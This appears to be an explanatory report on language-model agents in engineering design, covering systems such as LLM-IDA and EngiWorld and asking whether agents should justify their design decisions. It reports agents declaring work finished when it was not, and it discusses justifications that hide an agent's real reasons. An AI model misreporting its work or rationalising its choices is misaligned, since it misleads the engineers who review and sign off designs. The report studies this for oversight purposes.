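# Faithful and useful explanations from language-model agents in engineering design

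## How language-model agents take part in engineering design

Engineering design turns a need into a description of a product that someone can build and check. Language-model agents, programs in which a large language model operates other software, now do parts of this work. They read requirements, propose shapes and materials, set up simulations and write reports. Many of their decisions are matters of judgement, such as which load a part should withstand or which alloy to use, and the engineer who signs off the result has to decide whether to trust them. One proposal is to require agents to justify their design decisions. Evaluating this proposal requires some knowledge of what an agent does in a design project and what written records it leaves.

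Accounts of design divide it into stages, though their number and names vary. The requirements state what the product must do or withstand, in numbers where possible. A steel beam that sticks out from a wall and holds a machine at its free end might have to carry 2 kilonewtons, sag no more than 5 millimetres and weigh under 10 kilograms. At the concept stage, the designer chooses between options such as a solid bar, a hollow tube and a truss. Detailed design fixes the material, dimensions and joints. Analysis predicts how the beam will behave, usually with finite-element software, which divides the beam into many small pieces and calculates the forces and displacements in each. Verification compares the predictions, and later the results of physical tests, with every requirement. If the beam sags 7 millimetres, the designer returns to an earlier stage, so in practice the stages form a loop.

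*Intelligent Design 4.0* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for automating the whole design process, divides it slightly differently, into task clarification, concept design, embodiment design (giving the concept a rough physical form), detailed design and optimisation. It assigns an agent to each stage. Separate agents, which every stage can call on, run simulations and check requirements.

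### Agents and tool calls

The word "agent" has had dozens of definitions. Many builders of these systems now share the one that the software developer Simon Willison gave in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any software that the model can request, such as a materials database or a finite-element solver. In the 2025 note *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the US standards agency NIST lists simulations among the tools for analysis and also counts other agents as tools.

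The model itself only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's guide for developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". For the beam, a run could go like this:

1. The program around the model, often called the harness, sends the model the goal and a list of tools, with the inputs that each one accepts.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that gives the name of a tool and its inputs: the solver, a wall thickness of 6 millimetres, a load of 2 kilonewtons.
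3. The harness runs the solver.
4. The harness adds the solver's output, a sag of 7 millimetres, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model asks for another run with a thicker wall, or writes a final answer, which ends the loop.

In a multi-agent design system, several such agents have separate roles and pass results to one another. The roles may be less separate than they sound, since two agents can be the same model with different instructions and settings.

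### One system in detail: LLM-IDA

*LLM-Driven Framework for Industrial Design Automation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-IDA, a system that takes a request in ordinary language and returns an optimised design. The system has three layers. In L0, agents talk with the user to settle the requirements and form a first concept. In L1, agents add engineering knowledge and constraints, which narrows the range of designs worth simulating. In L2, agents write code that drives the drawing and simulation software. The experiments focus on L1 and L2.

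Four modules carry out the design work, and He and colleagues use a beam as an example to show what each one does. The beam has three sections, two of which can vary in length. Its left end is fixed, and a force acts on its right end. The goal is a beam that uses little material and bends little.

The specification module runs first. One of its agents analyses the request and another allocates tasks, and together they turn the sentence into a standard optimisation problem with four parts, {**x**, Ω, f, C}. Here **x** stands for the design variables (the two lengths), Ω for the range in which they may vary, f for the objectives (volume and maximum displacement) and C for the constraints. Each part then goes to the module that needs it.

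The quantification module receives the objectives and writes code to calculate them. For the beam, it writes a script for the simulation program Ansys that fixes the beam at one end and applies the force at the other. A tester agent runs the script, looks at a picture of the resulting stresses and decides whether the support and the force are in the right places. If the script crashes, the coding agent receives the error message and tries again.

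The surrogate module receives the variables and their ranges. Optimisation can need thousands of simulations, so this module runs only a few hundred and trains a small neural network on the results to imitate the solver. The prototyping module then receives the constraints, fills in a template for a standard optimisation algorithm and runs it. A beam with less material bends more, so the output is a Pareto front, the set of designs in which neither objective can improve without worsening the other.

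The hand-over has no place to record reasons. This matters because, in the beam example, the language model chose the loads and supports itself, from its general knowledge. The tester agent can check whether the force acts on the end of the beam, but not whether the product will experience that force in use, and the later modules optimise for it either way.

He and colleagues tested the system on 15 design problems: ten trusses, three pressure vessels, a robot arm and a microscopic switch. They generated 50 attempts per problem and reported pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts drawn from the 50 succeeds:

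pass@10 = average over problems of 1 − C(50 − c, 10) / C(50, 10)

where c is the number of successful attempts and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model several generations old, the full system scored 0.889. Without the built-in code templates the score fell to 0.779, without the code-testing step to 0.816, and without the task analysis to 0.664. The templates helped because models tend to invent commands for specialised engineering libraries. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, passed the Ansys launch function an option that does not exist.

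A system can reach a pass@10 of 0.889 even if most of its attempts fail. By the formula, a problem scores 0.89 when only 9 of the 50 attempts succeed. The average could also come from many easy problems and a few hopeless ones, so it is a poor guide to how often a single run works. An engineer who runs the system once, or who cannot tell the good attempt from the nine bad ones, would succeed less often than the score implies.

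The system took 249 seconds on average to set up and debug a problem, compared with 1,441 seconds for an engineer with over three years of Ansys experience. Both figures exclude solver time. The nearly sixfold gain is rough because it compares measured times for the system with estimated times for the engineer.

With 200 simulations instead of 5,200, the beam's Pareto front came within 2.8% of the full result on a standard measure. The system cut the volume of material in a motorcycle frame by 39.6%, while the maximum stress rose from 87.9 to 124.7 megapascals against a limit of 125. The saving used up nearly all of the safety margin below that limit, so the quality of the design depends on how well the limit was chosen. A person had to choose where the loads act, because the system could not identify those points from a finished 3D model.

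He and colleagues write that existing frameworks lack the explainability that human designers would offer, and give this as a motive for their work. Their experiments test whether the system completes realistic tasks, whether it beats a simpler method that looks up reference documents, how much set-up time it saves and whether each module contributes. They measure working code, time and optimisation quality, but not explainability. No engineer read or rated an explanation, or used one to find a mistake. Splitting the work into modules with visible intermediate results may well make it easier to follow, but the experiments don't test this.

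### The range of systems, and how well they work

In structural engineering, Chen and Bao (2025) built a system that designs concrete beams to the rules of a building code, described in *Multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant automated design of reinforced concrete*. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) lists its agents as a task dispatcher, a structural designer, a design evaluator and an expert consultant. Compared with the commercial program SAP2000 on 30 beams, Chen and Bao's system had a reported accuracy of 97% and a time saving of 90%.

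An industry case study, *Design Patterns for Compound Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Engineering* (2026), describes an assistant for engineers who already have simulation results and want to ask questions about them. Tool-using agents query Ansys data and the company's internal materials databases, and other agents coordinate them. In *An LLM-enabled Multi-Agent Autonomous Mechatronics Design Framework*, Wang, Lo and colleagues (2025) used agents to develop a physical product, a small boat that monitors water quality. A planning agent divided the work among agents for mechanical design, simulation, electronics and software. The simulation agent set up a simple smooth-flow analysis of the propeller alone, but needed substantial expert help with the turbulent flow that a fast propeller produces.

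Reliability depends heavily on the task. In *EngiAI*, Molinari, Felten and colleagues (2026) used a supervisor to coordinate seven agents and tested the system with several language models. The commercial models completed 96–97% of the steps on a beam problem. When the instructions made the next step depend on an earlier result, completion on a photonics problem dropped to 20–53%.

In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026), Yu, Tao and colleagues report the most ambitious result so far, in which a system called The AI Engineer designed the floating foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The system turned the requirements into a specification, optimised the shape and dimensions, produced drawings and a report, and scored its own candidate designs. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, granted the best candidate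 Approval in Principle, which is based on a review of the concept. The design uses 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. People remain responsible for detailed design and construction.

General-purpose agents do much worse when nobody has prepared the tools for them. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu et al., 2026) tested seven models from mid-2026 on a sample of 306 tasks in professional engineering software. Programs checked the geometry, simulation results and rule compliance in the files the agents produced. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. On tasks that required several programs in a set order, 6 of 168 runs (3.6%) succeeded.

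Much of that failure happens in passing work from one step to the next. When Gao and colleagues removed the prescribed programs and intermediate files from four of these tasks, 13 of 28 runs succeeded, whereas all 28 had failed before. In one failed run, a drawing lost its scale on import, and in another, a table of circuit-board parameters had the wrong column name. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, spent about three person-months preparing the tool connections and scoring for one type of structure, which probably explains much of the difference.

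### The four texts that a run leaves behind

People often call all the writing from a design run "the explanation". It is clearer to separate it into four texts, according to who or what writes each one and when. The examples use the same imaginary beam as above.

| Text | Written by | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model | While it works, before an answer and between tool calls | The sag is too large; a thicker wall adds weight but should fix it |
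| Justification | The model, when its instructions or a person ask for reasons | With the decision, or at any time after it | A 9 mm wall, to meet the 5 mm sag limit; the evidence is solver run 2; a 6 mm wall sagged too far |
| Self-report | The model | At the end of the run | The beam meets all requirements |
| Action log | The harness | Automatically, at each tool call | Solver; wall 9 mm; load 2 kN; sag 4.7 mm; finished without error |

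The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the hardest of the four to obtain. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as producing internal reasoning before they respond. Anthropic returns a summary of its models' reasoning, never the raw text, and on many models returns nothing unless the developer asks for it. According to the 2025 version of Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation, a different model wrote that summary. An engineering firm that files the "thinking" text with its design records may therefore be keeping another model's paraphrase of the reasoning.

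A justification gives a reader the requirement that the decision serves, the evidence, and the alternatives that the agent rejected, much like what engineers have long called design rationale. The tool loop produces one only if somebody asks. The timing of the request also matters, because if a reviewer asks in March why the agent chose a 9-millimetre wall in January, the model can draw on test results from February that played no part in the choice.

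An agent's self-report is the text a busy engineer is most likely to read, and it can be wrong. In one EngiWorld run, the agent gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the circuit board it came from, then stated in its final report that all requirements were met. Gao and colleagues found that the two strongest models failed mostly by declaring the work finished when it was not, which ended 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's. The checking programs caught the errors because they examined the files rather than the report.

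Every tool call passes through software outside the model, which can record the request and the result in an action log without relying on the model's account of either. Yu and colleagues kept such a log of tool calls, parameter changes and the solver's exit codes, and stored digital fingerprints of the files so that later alterations could be detected. When the classification society's reviewers sent three rounds of questions, the team could trace each questioned output to the calculation that produced it. For tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, the design team depends on the provider's record.

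An action log records that the solver ran with a load of 2 kilonewtons, but not why the agent chose that value. If a developer adds a "reason" field to each tool call, the log will also store an explanation. The model writes that explanation, so it deserves the same doubts as any other justification, however secure the log is.

When several agents share the work, the agent that writes the final report may not have chosen the load and may have received only its value. In a system with a hand-over like LLM-IDA's, a reporting agent that has to explain the load would have to find the reason in another agent's records or make one up.

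## The case for requiring agents to justify design decisions

A reporting agent can write a sound justification for a load of 2 kilonewtons on the beam without knowing why another agent chose that figure. The machine weighs 135 kilograms, so it exerts a force of about 1.3 kilonewtons, and a safety factor of 1.5 brings that to 2. Every step may be correct even if the agent that chose the load took the number from a similar problem in its training data. A justification gives good reasons for accepting a decision, but those reasons may have had no part in producing it, so it differs from a causal explanation, which identifies what did.

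Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for algorithmic decisions about people: explanations describe how a decision came about, while justifications aim to make it acceptable. In the situation Zhou and Joachims (2023) study, the group that makes decisions with the help of a model predicting reoffending must also explain them, so it has a motive to defend whatever it decided. They call an explanation given for that purpose a "justification", and contrast it with a good-faith account of the system. An agent told to justify its design is also being asked to defend it.

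Language models can justify design decisions they did not make. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 software problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub, each with the decision people had reached and their reasons. Five models, now several generations old, wrote rationales for these decisions. The models' rationales included between 63% and 72% of the human experts' arguments. About 27% of the models' arguments matched an expert's, and the researchers judged most of the others helpful. A convincing rationale is therefore weak evidence of how its writer reached the decision.

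### The parts of a justification

Research on design rationale predates language models by decades and has produced several notations. In an issue-based information system (IBIS), designers write down an issue, the possible positions, and the arguments for and against each. In Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), they compare possible answers to a design question against an explicit list of criteria. Stumpf's *Argumentation based Design Rationale* classifies both, along with Decision Representation Language (DRL), as semi-formal, meaning they are regular enough for software to process but loose enough for people to use spontaneously.

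QOC can also produce a number. In the version that Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, give to agents, every criterion c has a weight w(c), every option o receives a score s(o, c) on each criterion, and the option with the highest total wins:

total(o) = sum over criteria of w(c) × s(o, c)

For the beam, with invented scores out of 10, the table could look like this:

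| Option | Low weight (0.5) | Stiffness (0.3) | Ease of manufacture (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid bar | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Hollow tube | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Truss | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7.5 |

The tube scores slightly higher. If low weight counted for 0.6 and ease of manufacture for 0.1, the truss would score higher, by 8.1 to 7.7. This table shows a reviewer that the choice depends on how much the company wants to avoid welding a truss, which would not be clear from the sentence "we chose a tube because it is light and easy to make".

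Engineers mostly write reports, and the Feature-Specification-Evidence (FSE) framework suits reports better. The feature is the part of the product that needs a reason, the specification is the requirement it serves, and the evidence is the test, calculation or research that led the designer to choose the feature. For example, the beam has a 9-millimetre wall (feature) to keep its sag below 5 millimetres under a load of 2 kilonewtons (specification), and solver run 2 predicted a sag of 4.7 millimetres (evidence). FSE has no fixed place for rejected alternatives, which are central to QOC.

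In *Evaluating Design Rationale*, Mirabito, Liu and Goucher-Lambert tested whether the FSE structure improves rationales. They generated 2,250 rationales with GPT, some in FSE form and some unstructured, and two raters scored 512 of them on five dimensions of quality. The structured ones scored higher on all five. The journal version, *Characterizing Design Rationales Using Computational Linguistics and Human Evaluations* (2025), adds statistical models that predict the experts' ratings from language patterns, so that software can grade rationales in bulk. Both results concern how good a rationale looks to a reader, so a language model could score highly for a well-formed rationale even if it made the decision for other reasons or the decision was wrong.

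The beam example also leaves out the assumption that the machine only rests on the beam and doesn't shake it. Neither FSE nor QOC explicitly includes assumptions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build such systems, recommends that a design record identify the property sought, its assumptions and the component responsible for it. A full justification therefore needs the assumptions as well as the requirement, the evidence and the rejected alternatives.

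### The argument

The case for demanding such justifications from agents has five premises:

1. Wrong early decisions are costly, and they are hard to see in the finished output.
2. A reviewer needs the reasons for a decision in order to find these errors.
3. The reasons that an agent states reflect what drove its decision.
4. Reviewers can use the stated reasons to find errors.
5. The benefit of finding those errors exceeds the cost of writing and reading the reasons.

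If all five premises hold, agents should justify their design decisions. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and the experiments that test them, on agents' stated reasons and on readers, are covered later in this report. The other three premises depend more on how design work is organised, and most of the objections in principle concern them.

The argument still holds in some cases where premise 3 is false. If solver run 2 did predict a sag of 4.7 millimetres, the reviewer can accept the wall thickness whatever led the agent to it. The failure matters when the reviewer would have objected to the real cause of the decision. Suppose an agent picks an aluminium alloy because the database returned an error for every steel, and then cites corrosion resistance. The reviewer checks the claim about corrosion and finds it true, but never learns that the agent chose the alloy without comparing it to anything.

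The philosopher John Zerilli offers a moderate standard for premise 3. He argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and goals will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided that it can track the system's behaviour. The corrosion story fails even this standard, because it implies that the agent would reconsider the alloy for a beam that stays dry indoors, and the agent would not.

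### Errors that pass every check

The load on the beam illustrates premise 1 most clearly. Suppose the machine vibrates and its peak force is 3 kilonewtons. In ordinary elastic analysis, sag is proportional to load, so the beam will sag 4.7 × 3/2, or about 7 millimetres, against a limit of 5. Because the mistake is in the load requirement, nothing in the files looks wrong. The solver ran without error, the action log is complete, and the self-report truthfully lists every requirement as met.

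Adding more agents does not necessarily help. Jansen and Pehlke warn that when one agent invents a figure, the error can carry through later steps and distort the overall result. A second agent assigned to check the first may miss the same error. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, points out that agents that run on the same model, or work from the same instructions or retrieved documents, can make correlated errors, so agreement between them looks more reassuring than it should. LLM-IDA, the design system that chose its own loads, is exposed to this risk because its language model handles all error detection without a person, which He and colleagues list as an advantage.

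These accounts describe how errors could spread, but neither Melo nor Jansen and Pehlke measure how often this happens in engineering. The claim about cost rests on the general experience that a change costs far more once the tooling exists than while the design is still on paper. Premise 1 is plausible on those grounds, at least for decisions that later steps take as given.

### Checking the design instead of the reasons

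One objection to Premise 2 is that a bridge stands or falls regardless of what its designer was thinking, so reviewers should test the design and ignore the reasons. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, a philosophical article on whether AI must be explicable, supports part of this objection by arguing that the result of a process needs explaining, not the process itself. Nobody requires all decision-makers to be able to explain every decision they make.

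Independent tests can check much of an agent's design work better than a written justification can. For example, a second, independent solver run can check whether a beam sags less than 5 millimetres under 2 kilonewtons. But the agent still needs to justify the figures that the test assumes, such as the load. If the agent chose the wrong load, a reviewer who repeats the calculation with that load will repeat the mistake.

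A reviewer could work out the load from the machine's data sheet without reading the agent's reasons, so "needs" in premise 2 is too strong. An independent check also keeps the agent's figure from influencing the reviewer's, but it costs far more, and few firms would pay for it on every decision. Reasons make a wrong assumption easier to find, mainly by showing the reviewer where the assumptions are. An engineer who knows that the machine vibrates could spot the wrong assumption from a line such as "load: static weight of the machine × 1.5".

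The same article allows for this. It says people have to explain themselves when their decisions require explanation, and it recommends a similar approach for AI. In design, that suggests asking an agent for reasons where it used judgement, such as in choosing loads, safety factors and materials or interpreting vague requirements, and relying on tests for the rest.

### Human engineers also rationalise

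People rarely design in the orderly way that their reports suggest. Software engineers long hoped to derive programs from specifications as mathematicians derive theorems from axioms. In *A rational design process*, Parnas and Clements (1986) explained why no real project will manage this, but recommended that designers write the documents that such a process would have produced even so. *A Rational Computing Process* (2013), a later commentary, explains that the tidy version lets other people retrace the designers' thinking "without heroic effort", and adds that published proofs and experiments are tidied up in much the same way.

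If it is good practice for people to give a cleaned-up account of their design reasoning, it seems unfair to demand the true history from agents. The comparison does show that a justification can be valuable without recording how the designer reached the decision. A maintenance engineer who wants to drill a hole in the beam ten years later needs to know what the wall thickness is for, and has little use for the order in which the designer thought of things.

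The comparison is weaker for a reviewer who is looking for errors. Melo notes that a human colleague can usually say why they made a change, which requirement it addresses and what risks remain. Engineers who write a tidy report often remember what it left out, such as a skipped test, and they have a professional reputation to lose. A model asked to explain a change constructs a new answer from whatever records are in its input. An engineer who struggles to justify a choice may notice that the choice is bad, whereas a model can produce a fluent case for either the tube or the truss in seconds. Older explanation software builds an approximate model of a black box after the event, and according to *Justifiability and AI*, critics already regard its output as mere rationalisation.

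### Cost, formality and false assurance

Attempts to make people record their reasons have a poor history. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991), which looks back on years of building tools for this purpose, argues that recording arguments helps with maintenance and redesign and makes designers reflect more critically. It also reports fundamental obstacles and concludes, "Argumentation does not naturally serve design; it must be made to do so." Zhou, Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to developers lacking motivation and putting in too little effort.

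Agents spare engineers almost all the effort of writing justifications. Engineers may also lose one benefit of writing them, because they no longer have to think the argument through. Someone still has to read the justifications, and longer ones take more effort. Melo describes how a human check can become nominal, formally present but too rushed or poorly supported to amount to control. If an agent gives five paragraphs of reasons for every wall thickness, reviewers will probably rush their approvals.

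A rough calculation shows when a justification is worth having. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong, Δ the increase in the reviewer's chance of catching the error because of the justification, L the money saved by catching it now instead of later, and k the cost of producing and reading the text. The justification pays for itself when

p × Δ × L > k

If p is 5%, Δ is 10 percentage points and L is €50,000 (all invented figures), the left-hand side is €250, which would buy a few hours of an engineer's time at most firms' internal rates, or much less at a consultant's rates. For a decision where a late correction costs €500, it is €2.50, and the justification isn't worth opening. If a rule covered every decision, most of the money spent following it would therefore be wasted on small ones.

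Δ can also be negative. A persuasive but mistaken reason may stop a reviewer from making a necessary check, and then the justification does harm even if it requires no extra resources. Zhou, Li and colleagues classed 1.6–3.2% of the models' arguments as potentially misleading. At that rate, a project with 100 decisions and five arguments for each would contain 8 to 16 such arguments, written as fluently as the rest. Premise 5 thus depends on premise 4, since only experiments with readers can show whether Δ is positive. Melo proposes measuring the time a developer takes to reach an informed judgement about a suggestion, and notes that a very short time can indicate too much trust.

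### Free prose and structured records

An agent required to justify a design decision can write a paragraph or fill in a structured record, such as a QOC table, with separate places for the requirement, the evidence and the alternatives. In *Opportunities for Large Language Models and Discourse in Engineering Design*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2023) made an early case for something close to the structured record. Engineering firms archive shapes, stress distributions and simulation results, but seldom the argument that connects them. Göpfert and colleagues proposed storing that argument as a separate digital object, divided into stages and recurring components, so that the next product team can find past decisions and the alternatives to them.

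A prose justification can include any consideration, even one that nobody foresaw when designing a form, but it can also leave something out without the reader noticing. In a structured record, an empty "assumptions" field is immediately visible, and ordinary software can check some of the contents, such as whether solver run 2 exists in the action log and whether it returned 4.7 millimetres.

Several recent systems work this way. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (2026) presents Sdlicit, a set of seven agents that helps software teams record architectural decisions. The paper documents the tool's own design in a table that lists each decision, its rationale and the trade-off the developers accepted, which free prose tends to leave out. If an engineer saves a decision without listing the requirements it serves, the tool infers them and fills in the links. These links are guesses about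 the engineer's reasons, so later readers need to be able to tell them from links the engineer declared. In engineering, *Design Coco-pilot* uses quality function deployment, an established method that relates customers' needs to technical features in a matrix. The matrix guides a group of agents, which the developers used to design an assistant for pilots. Licensed pilots and aviation experts took part in the evaluation, which supports the quality of the design but provides little evidence on whether the matrix helped anyone check it.

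Requiring a structured format for justifications can also cause problems. In one of Buckingham Shum's (1995) studies of designers using QOC, a layout of separate, competing options proved unsuitable while they were developing a single complex idea step by step. Much of an agent's work is similarly incremental, such as running a solver, thickening a wall and running the solver again. If the agent must then list three rejected options, it may invent some that it never considered.

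### Structured processes in practice

The fullest tests of the structured form come from outside engineering design. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, built a pipeline around the Sensitivity Model of Frederic Vester, a method for working out which factors in a complicated system drive the others. It works as follows:

1. An agent turns the user's question into a description of the system, with its goal, its boundaries and at least five stakeholders.
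2. For each stakeholder, an agent proposes three to five variables, such as fuel prices. Another agent merges the duplicates.
3. An agent scores the influence of every variable on every other, from 0 (none) to 3 (a small change has a large effect), and notes whether the effect is an increase or a decrease.
4. An ordinary program adds up the scores. A variable's active sum is its total influence on the others, and its passive sum is their total influence on it. Variables above average on both are "critical", those above average only on the active sum are "active", those above average only on the passive sum are "reactive", and the rest are "buffering".
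5. The program looks for feedback loops, and a last agent writes a recommendation from the results.

Pehlke and Jansen ran the pipeline 100 times with GPT-5 on a question about shipping clothes from Shanghai to the Nordic countries. They compared the results with a human study of the same problem by IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, which had identified 26 factors. On average, a run matched 55.5% of these factors, with single runs ranging from 23% to 81%. The average was 62.9% for the 18 factors about the transport system and 38.8% for the other eight, which concerned the company's internal affairs, a subject the question did not mention. The test for a match was generous, since it accepted moderately similar wording and let one broad factor count for several narrow ones.

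Where the factors matched, the pipeline and the human study gave them the same role 56.6% of the time. Together, the two averages imply that roughly three in ten of the human study's factors appeared with the same role. Pehlke and Jansen reply that small shifts in the scores can change a variable's role, and that human workshops would vary too. That is reasonable, but it means a reader can trace a recommendation back to the matrix and still not know whether another run would have supported it.

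A model judge, also from the GPT-5 family, rated the runs much higher, at an average of 92.97 out of 100, and gave a reconstruction of the human study 93. Pehlke and Jansen take these scores as evidence that the pipeline reliably follows the method. But the judge gave the runs an average of 11.18 out of 14 for scenario design, even though the pipeline leaves out the scenario and simulation steps of Vester's method. The high score probably reflects the appearance of a complete analysis.

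Jansen and Pehlke tested QOC on 102 investment proposals to an online organisation whose members vote on how to spend shared funds. The members had approved 70 of them. Agents in the roles of different stakeholders supplied options, criteria and scores, and the researchers repeated the exercise with seven models. The smallest, OSS-20b, approved 97 proposals and agreed with the members on 74% of them. GPT-5 approved 27 and agreed on 52%. Jansen and Pehlke nevertheless rate GPT-5 best, because their measure penalises a wrong approval ten times as heavily as a wrong rejection. GPT-5's total penalty was 76 and OSS-20b's was 270. Rejecting every proposal would have given a penalty of 70, lower than any model's. The more useful result is that different models reached opposite decisions using the same transparent procedure.

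Agents also played out the Cuban Missile Crisis 60 times as a game of alternating moves. In 56 runs the crisis de-escalated overall, as it did in history. The individual moves matched history much less often. In the 43 runs with four moves, the first, second and third moves matched the historical ones in 53%, 44% and 35% of cases. Reaching the historical outcome therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents followed the historical reasoning, particularly when the model has probably read how the crisis ended.

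Jansen and Pehlke describe the limit of all these systems as an "explainability barrier". It separates the tables, weights and sums, which anyone can inspect, from the language model's reasons for each score, which remain hidden. When a program computes the choice from the table, the scores are certain to determine the choice, which reasons given in prose are not, and a reviewer can change a score and see what happens. Premise 3 then holds for that step by construction, and the remaining doubt is about the scores themselves, such as why the model gave the truss a 3 for ease of manufacture. This works only if the agent fills in the table before it chooses. If it has already settled on the tube and picks scores to match, the table is no better as an explanation than free prose.

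## Justifying the analysis of requirements

In the beam example, an agent made the costly mistake before any solver ran, when it read a request about a machine and wrote down a load that ignored the machine's vibration. *MARQ* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that, compared with fixing a requirement straight away, correcting it costs about 8 times as much during design, 20 times during manufacture, 100 times during testing and over 1,500 times once the product is in use. These multiples probably vary a lot between industries, but they make it sensible to ask an agent for its reasons when it writes requirements.

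An agent that analyses requirements decides which statements in the client's documents count as requirements, what numbers should replace vague words, which further requirements follow from the stated ones, and how to settle conflicts between them.

### What the justification has to show

A brief mixes requirements with background, wishes and sales talk, so the agent should quote the source passage for each requirement it adopts and list the statements it left out. Models can add requirements as well as lose them. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) reports that five small models sometimes invented requirements when writing specifications from app reviews. In an aerospace example from *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026), the words "switches from rate damp" limit a rule to a change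 out of one operating mode. A model can drop that condition and still produce a formal specification with correct syntax.

When the agent replaces a vague word with a number, it needs to show the reader how it interpreted the word, which interpretations it rejected and where the number came from. When it derives one requirement from another, it needs to show the original requirement and the calculation that connects them. For example, a 20-watt pump that must run for six hours after dark needs a battery of at least 120 watt-hours, and that figure has to change if the pump changes. When requirements conflict, such as a weight limit of 150 grams in the brief and 200 grams on a drawing, the agent should show both passages and the rule it used to choose between them, though often it should leave the choice to the client.

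The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) publishes quality criteria that a reviewer can apply to the result. A requirement is "necessary" if some need or higher-level requirement calls for it, "unambiguous" if all its readers can interpret it in only one way, and "correct" if it accurately represents its source. The main reason to insist on the source passage is that nobody can judge correctness without it.

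### From "near the exhaust" to a temperature limit

Suppose a client needs a bracket to hold a sensor cable on an engine, and the brief includes the requirement "The bracket must survive near the exhaust." This doesn't specify how near, how hot or for how long. "Survive" is also ambiguous, since a bracket could avoid melting but still bend enough to drop the cable onto the exhaust pipe.

The agent first has to decide which temperature matters. The exhaust gas might be at 600 °C, the surface of the pipe at 400 °C, and a part 40 millimetres away at 180 °C. Only the last figure describes what the bracket will experience. Suppose it comes from a measurement on an earlier engine at full power, in air at 25 °C. The new engine must also run in air at 45 °C. If the part stays the same number of degrees hotter than the air, the hot day adds 20 °C. The agent then adds a margin of 30 °C for measurement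 error and differences between engines:

limit = 180 + (45 − 25) + 30 = 230 °C

The requirement becomes: "The bracket shall carry 50 newtons at 230 °C for 2,000 hours with at most 1 millimetre of permanent bending. Verification: oven test." The justification could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source passage | Client's brief, page 2: "must survive near the exhaust" |
| Interpretation | "Near" means 40 mm, from the layout drawing; "survive" means that the bracket still holds the cable clear of the pipe |
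| Rejected reading | 400 °C, the surface of the pipe, because the bracket does not touch it |
| Evidence | 180 °C, measured on the earlier engine |
| Assumptions | The new exhaust runs no hotter; air keeps moving past the bracket |
| Confidence | Fairly high for the hot-day correction; low for the margin, which has no data behind it |
| Question for the client | Does the engine ever stop straight after running at full power? |

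The question could change the answer because the bracket may briefly get hotter after a sudden stop, when the air has stopped moving but the pipe is still hot, than it ever does while the engine runs.

The record should also keep the expected temperature of 200 °C separate from the 30 °C margin. If an agent choosing a material receives only "230 °C", it may add its own margin, and the two margins together could rule out a suitable material.

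### Whether models notice vague and faulty requirements

An agent can write such a record only if it notices that "near" needs interpreting. *From Specifications to Prompts* (Vogelsang, 2024) gives an early example in which ChatGPT had to program a dice game where a player loses if their points are "too low". ChatGPT set the limit at zero without asking or mentioning that it had made a choice.

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on a larger scale in software. They had a model rewrite the instructions for 1,304 programming tasks in four ambiguous ways: with a word that has two meanings, unclear grammar, a phrase with two readings or a missing detail. Six models released between 2023 and January 2025 then each wrote five programs for each instruction. On one set of 164 tasks, 14% of the pairs of GPT-4 programs behaved differently from each other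 when the instruction was clear, and 28% when it was ambiguous. For DeepSeek-V3, the share rose from 7% to 17%. An agent that analysed the exhaust sentence twice might similarly arrive at two temperature limits and give a tidy reason for each.

Asking the models whether an instruction was ambiguous did not solve the problem, because about half of the instructions they flagged were clear. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the ambiguous words in one set with a precision of 51%. If the set contained equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions, it also flagged about 94% of the clear ones. A client who gets a question about nearly every sentence will soon stop answering. In another set, when the ambiguity came from the grammar, Claude 3.5 located the problem or offered possible readings in only 25% of cases, and otherwise gave at most a general warning.

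Newer models still miss important faults. Shefa and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station, together with the project description and INCOSE's definitions. Three reviewers had already agreed on the faults, including nine requirements that failed the "correct" criterion. In a typical run, Opus 5 missed eight of these nine and GPT-5.6 Sol missed six. Opus 5's result hardly varied over 100 runs, so an engineer who took agreement between repeated runs as a sign of confidence would have been falsely reassured.

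Both models typically found all nine faults once they had a checklist of rules that captured how the reviewers applied each criterion. The F1 score, which combines the share of real faults found with the share of flags that were right, rose from 0.55 to 0.80 for Opus 5 and from 0.52 to 0.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also raised more false alarms, flagging 41% of the sound judgements instead of 34%. The checklist and the answer key came from the same panel, so the gain shows that the models can apply that panel's standards, which another firm's engineers might not share. A firm that wants consistent interpretations could write down its own rules and have the agent cite the one it used.

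### The solar-powered water filter

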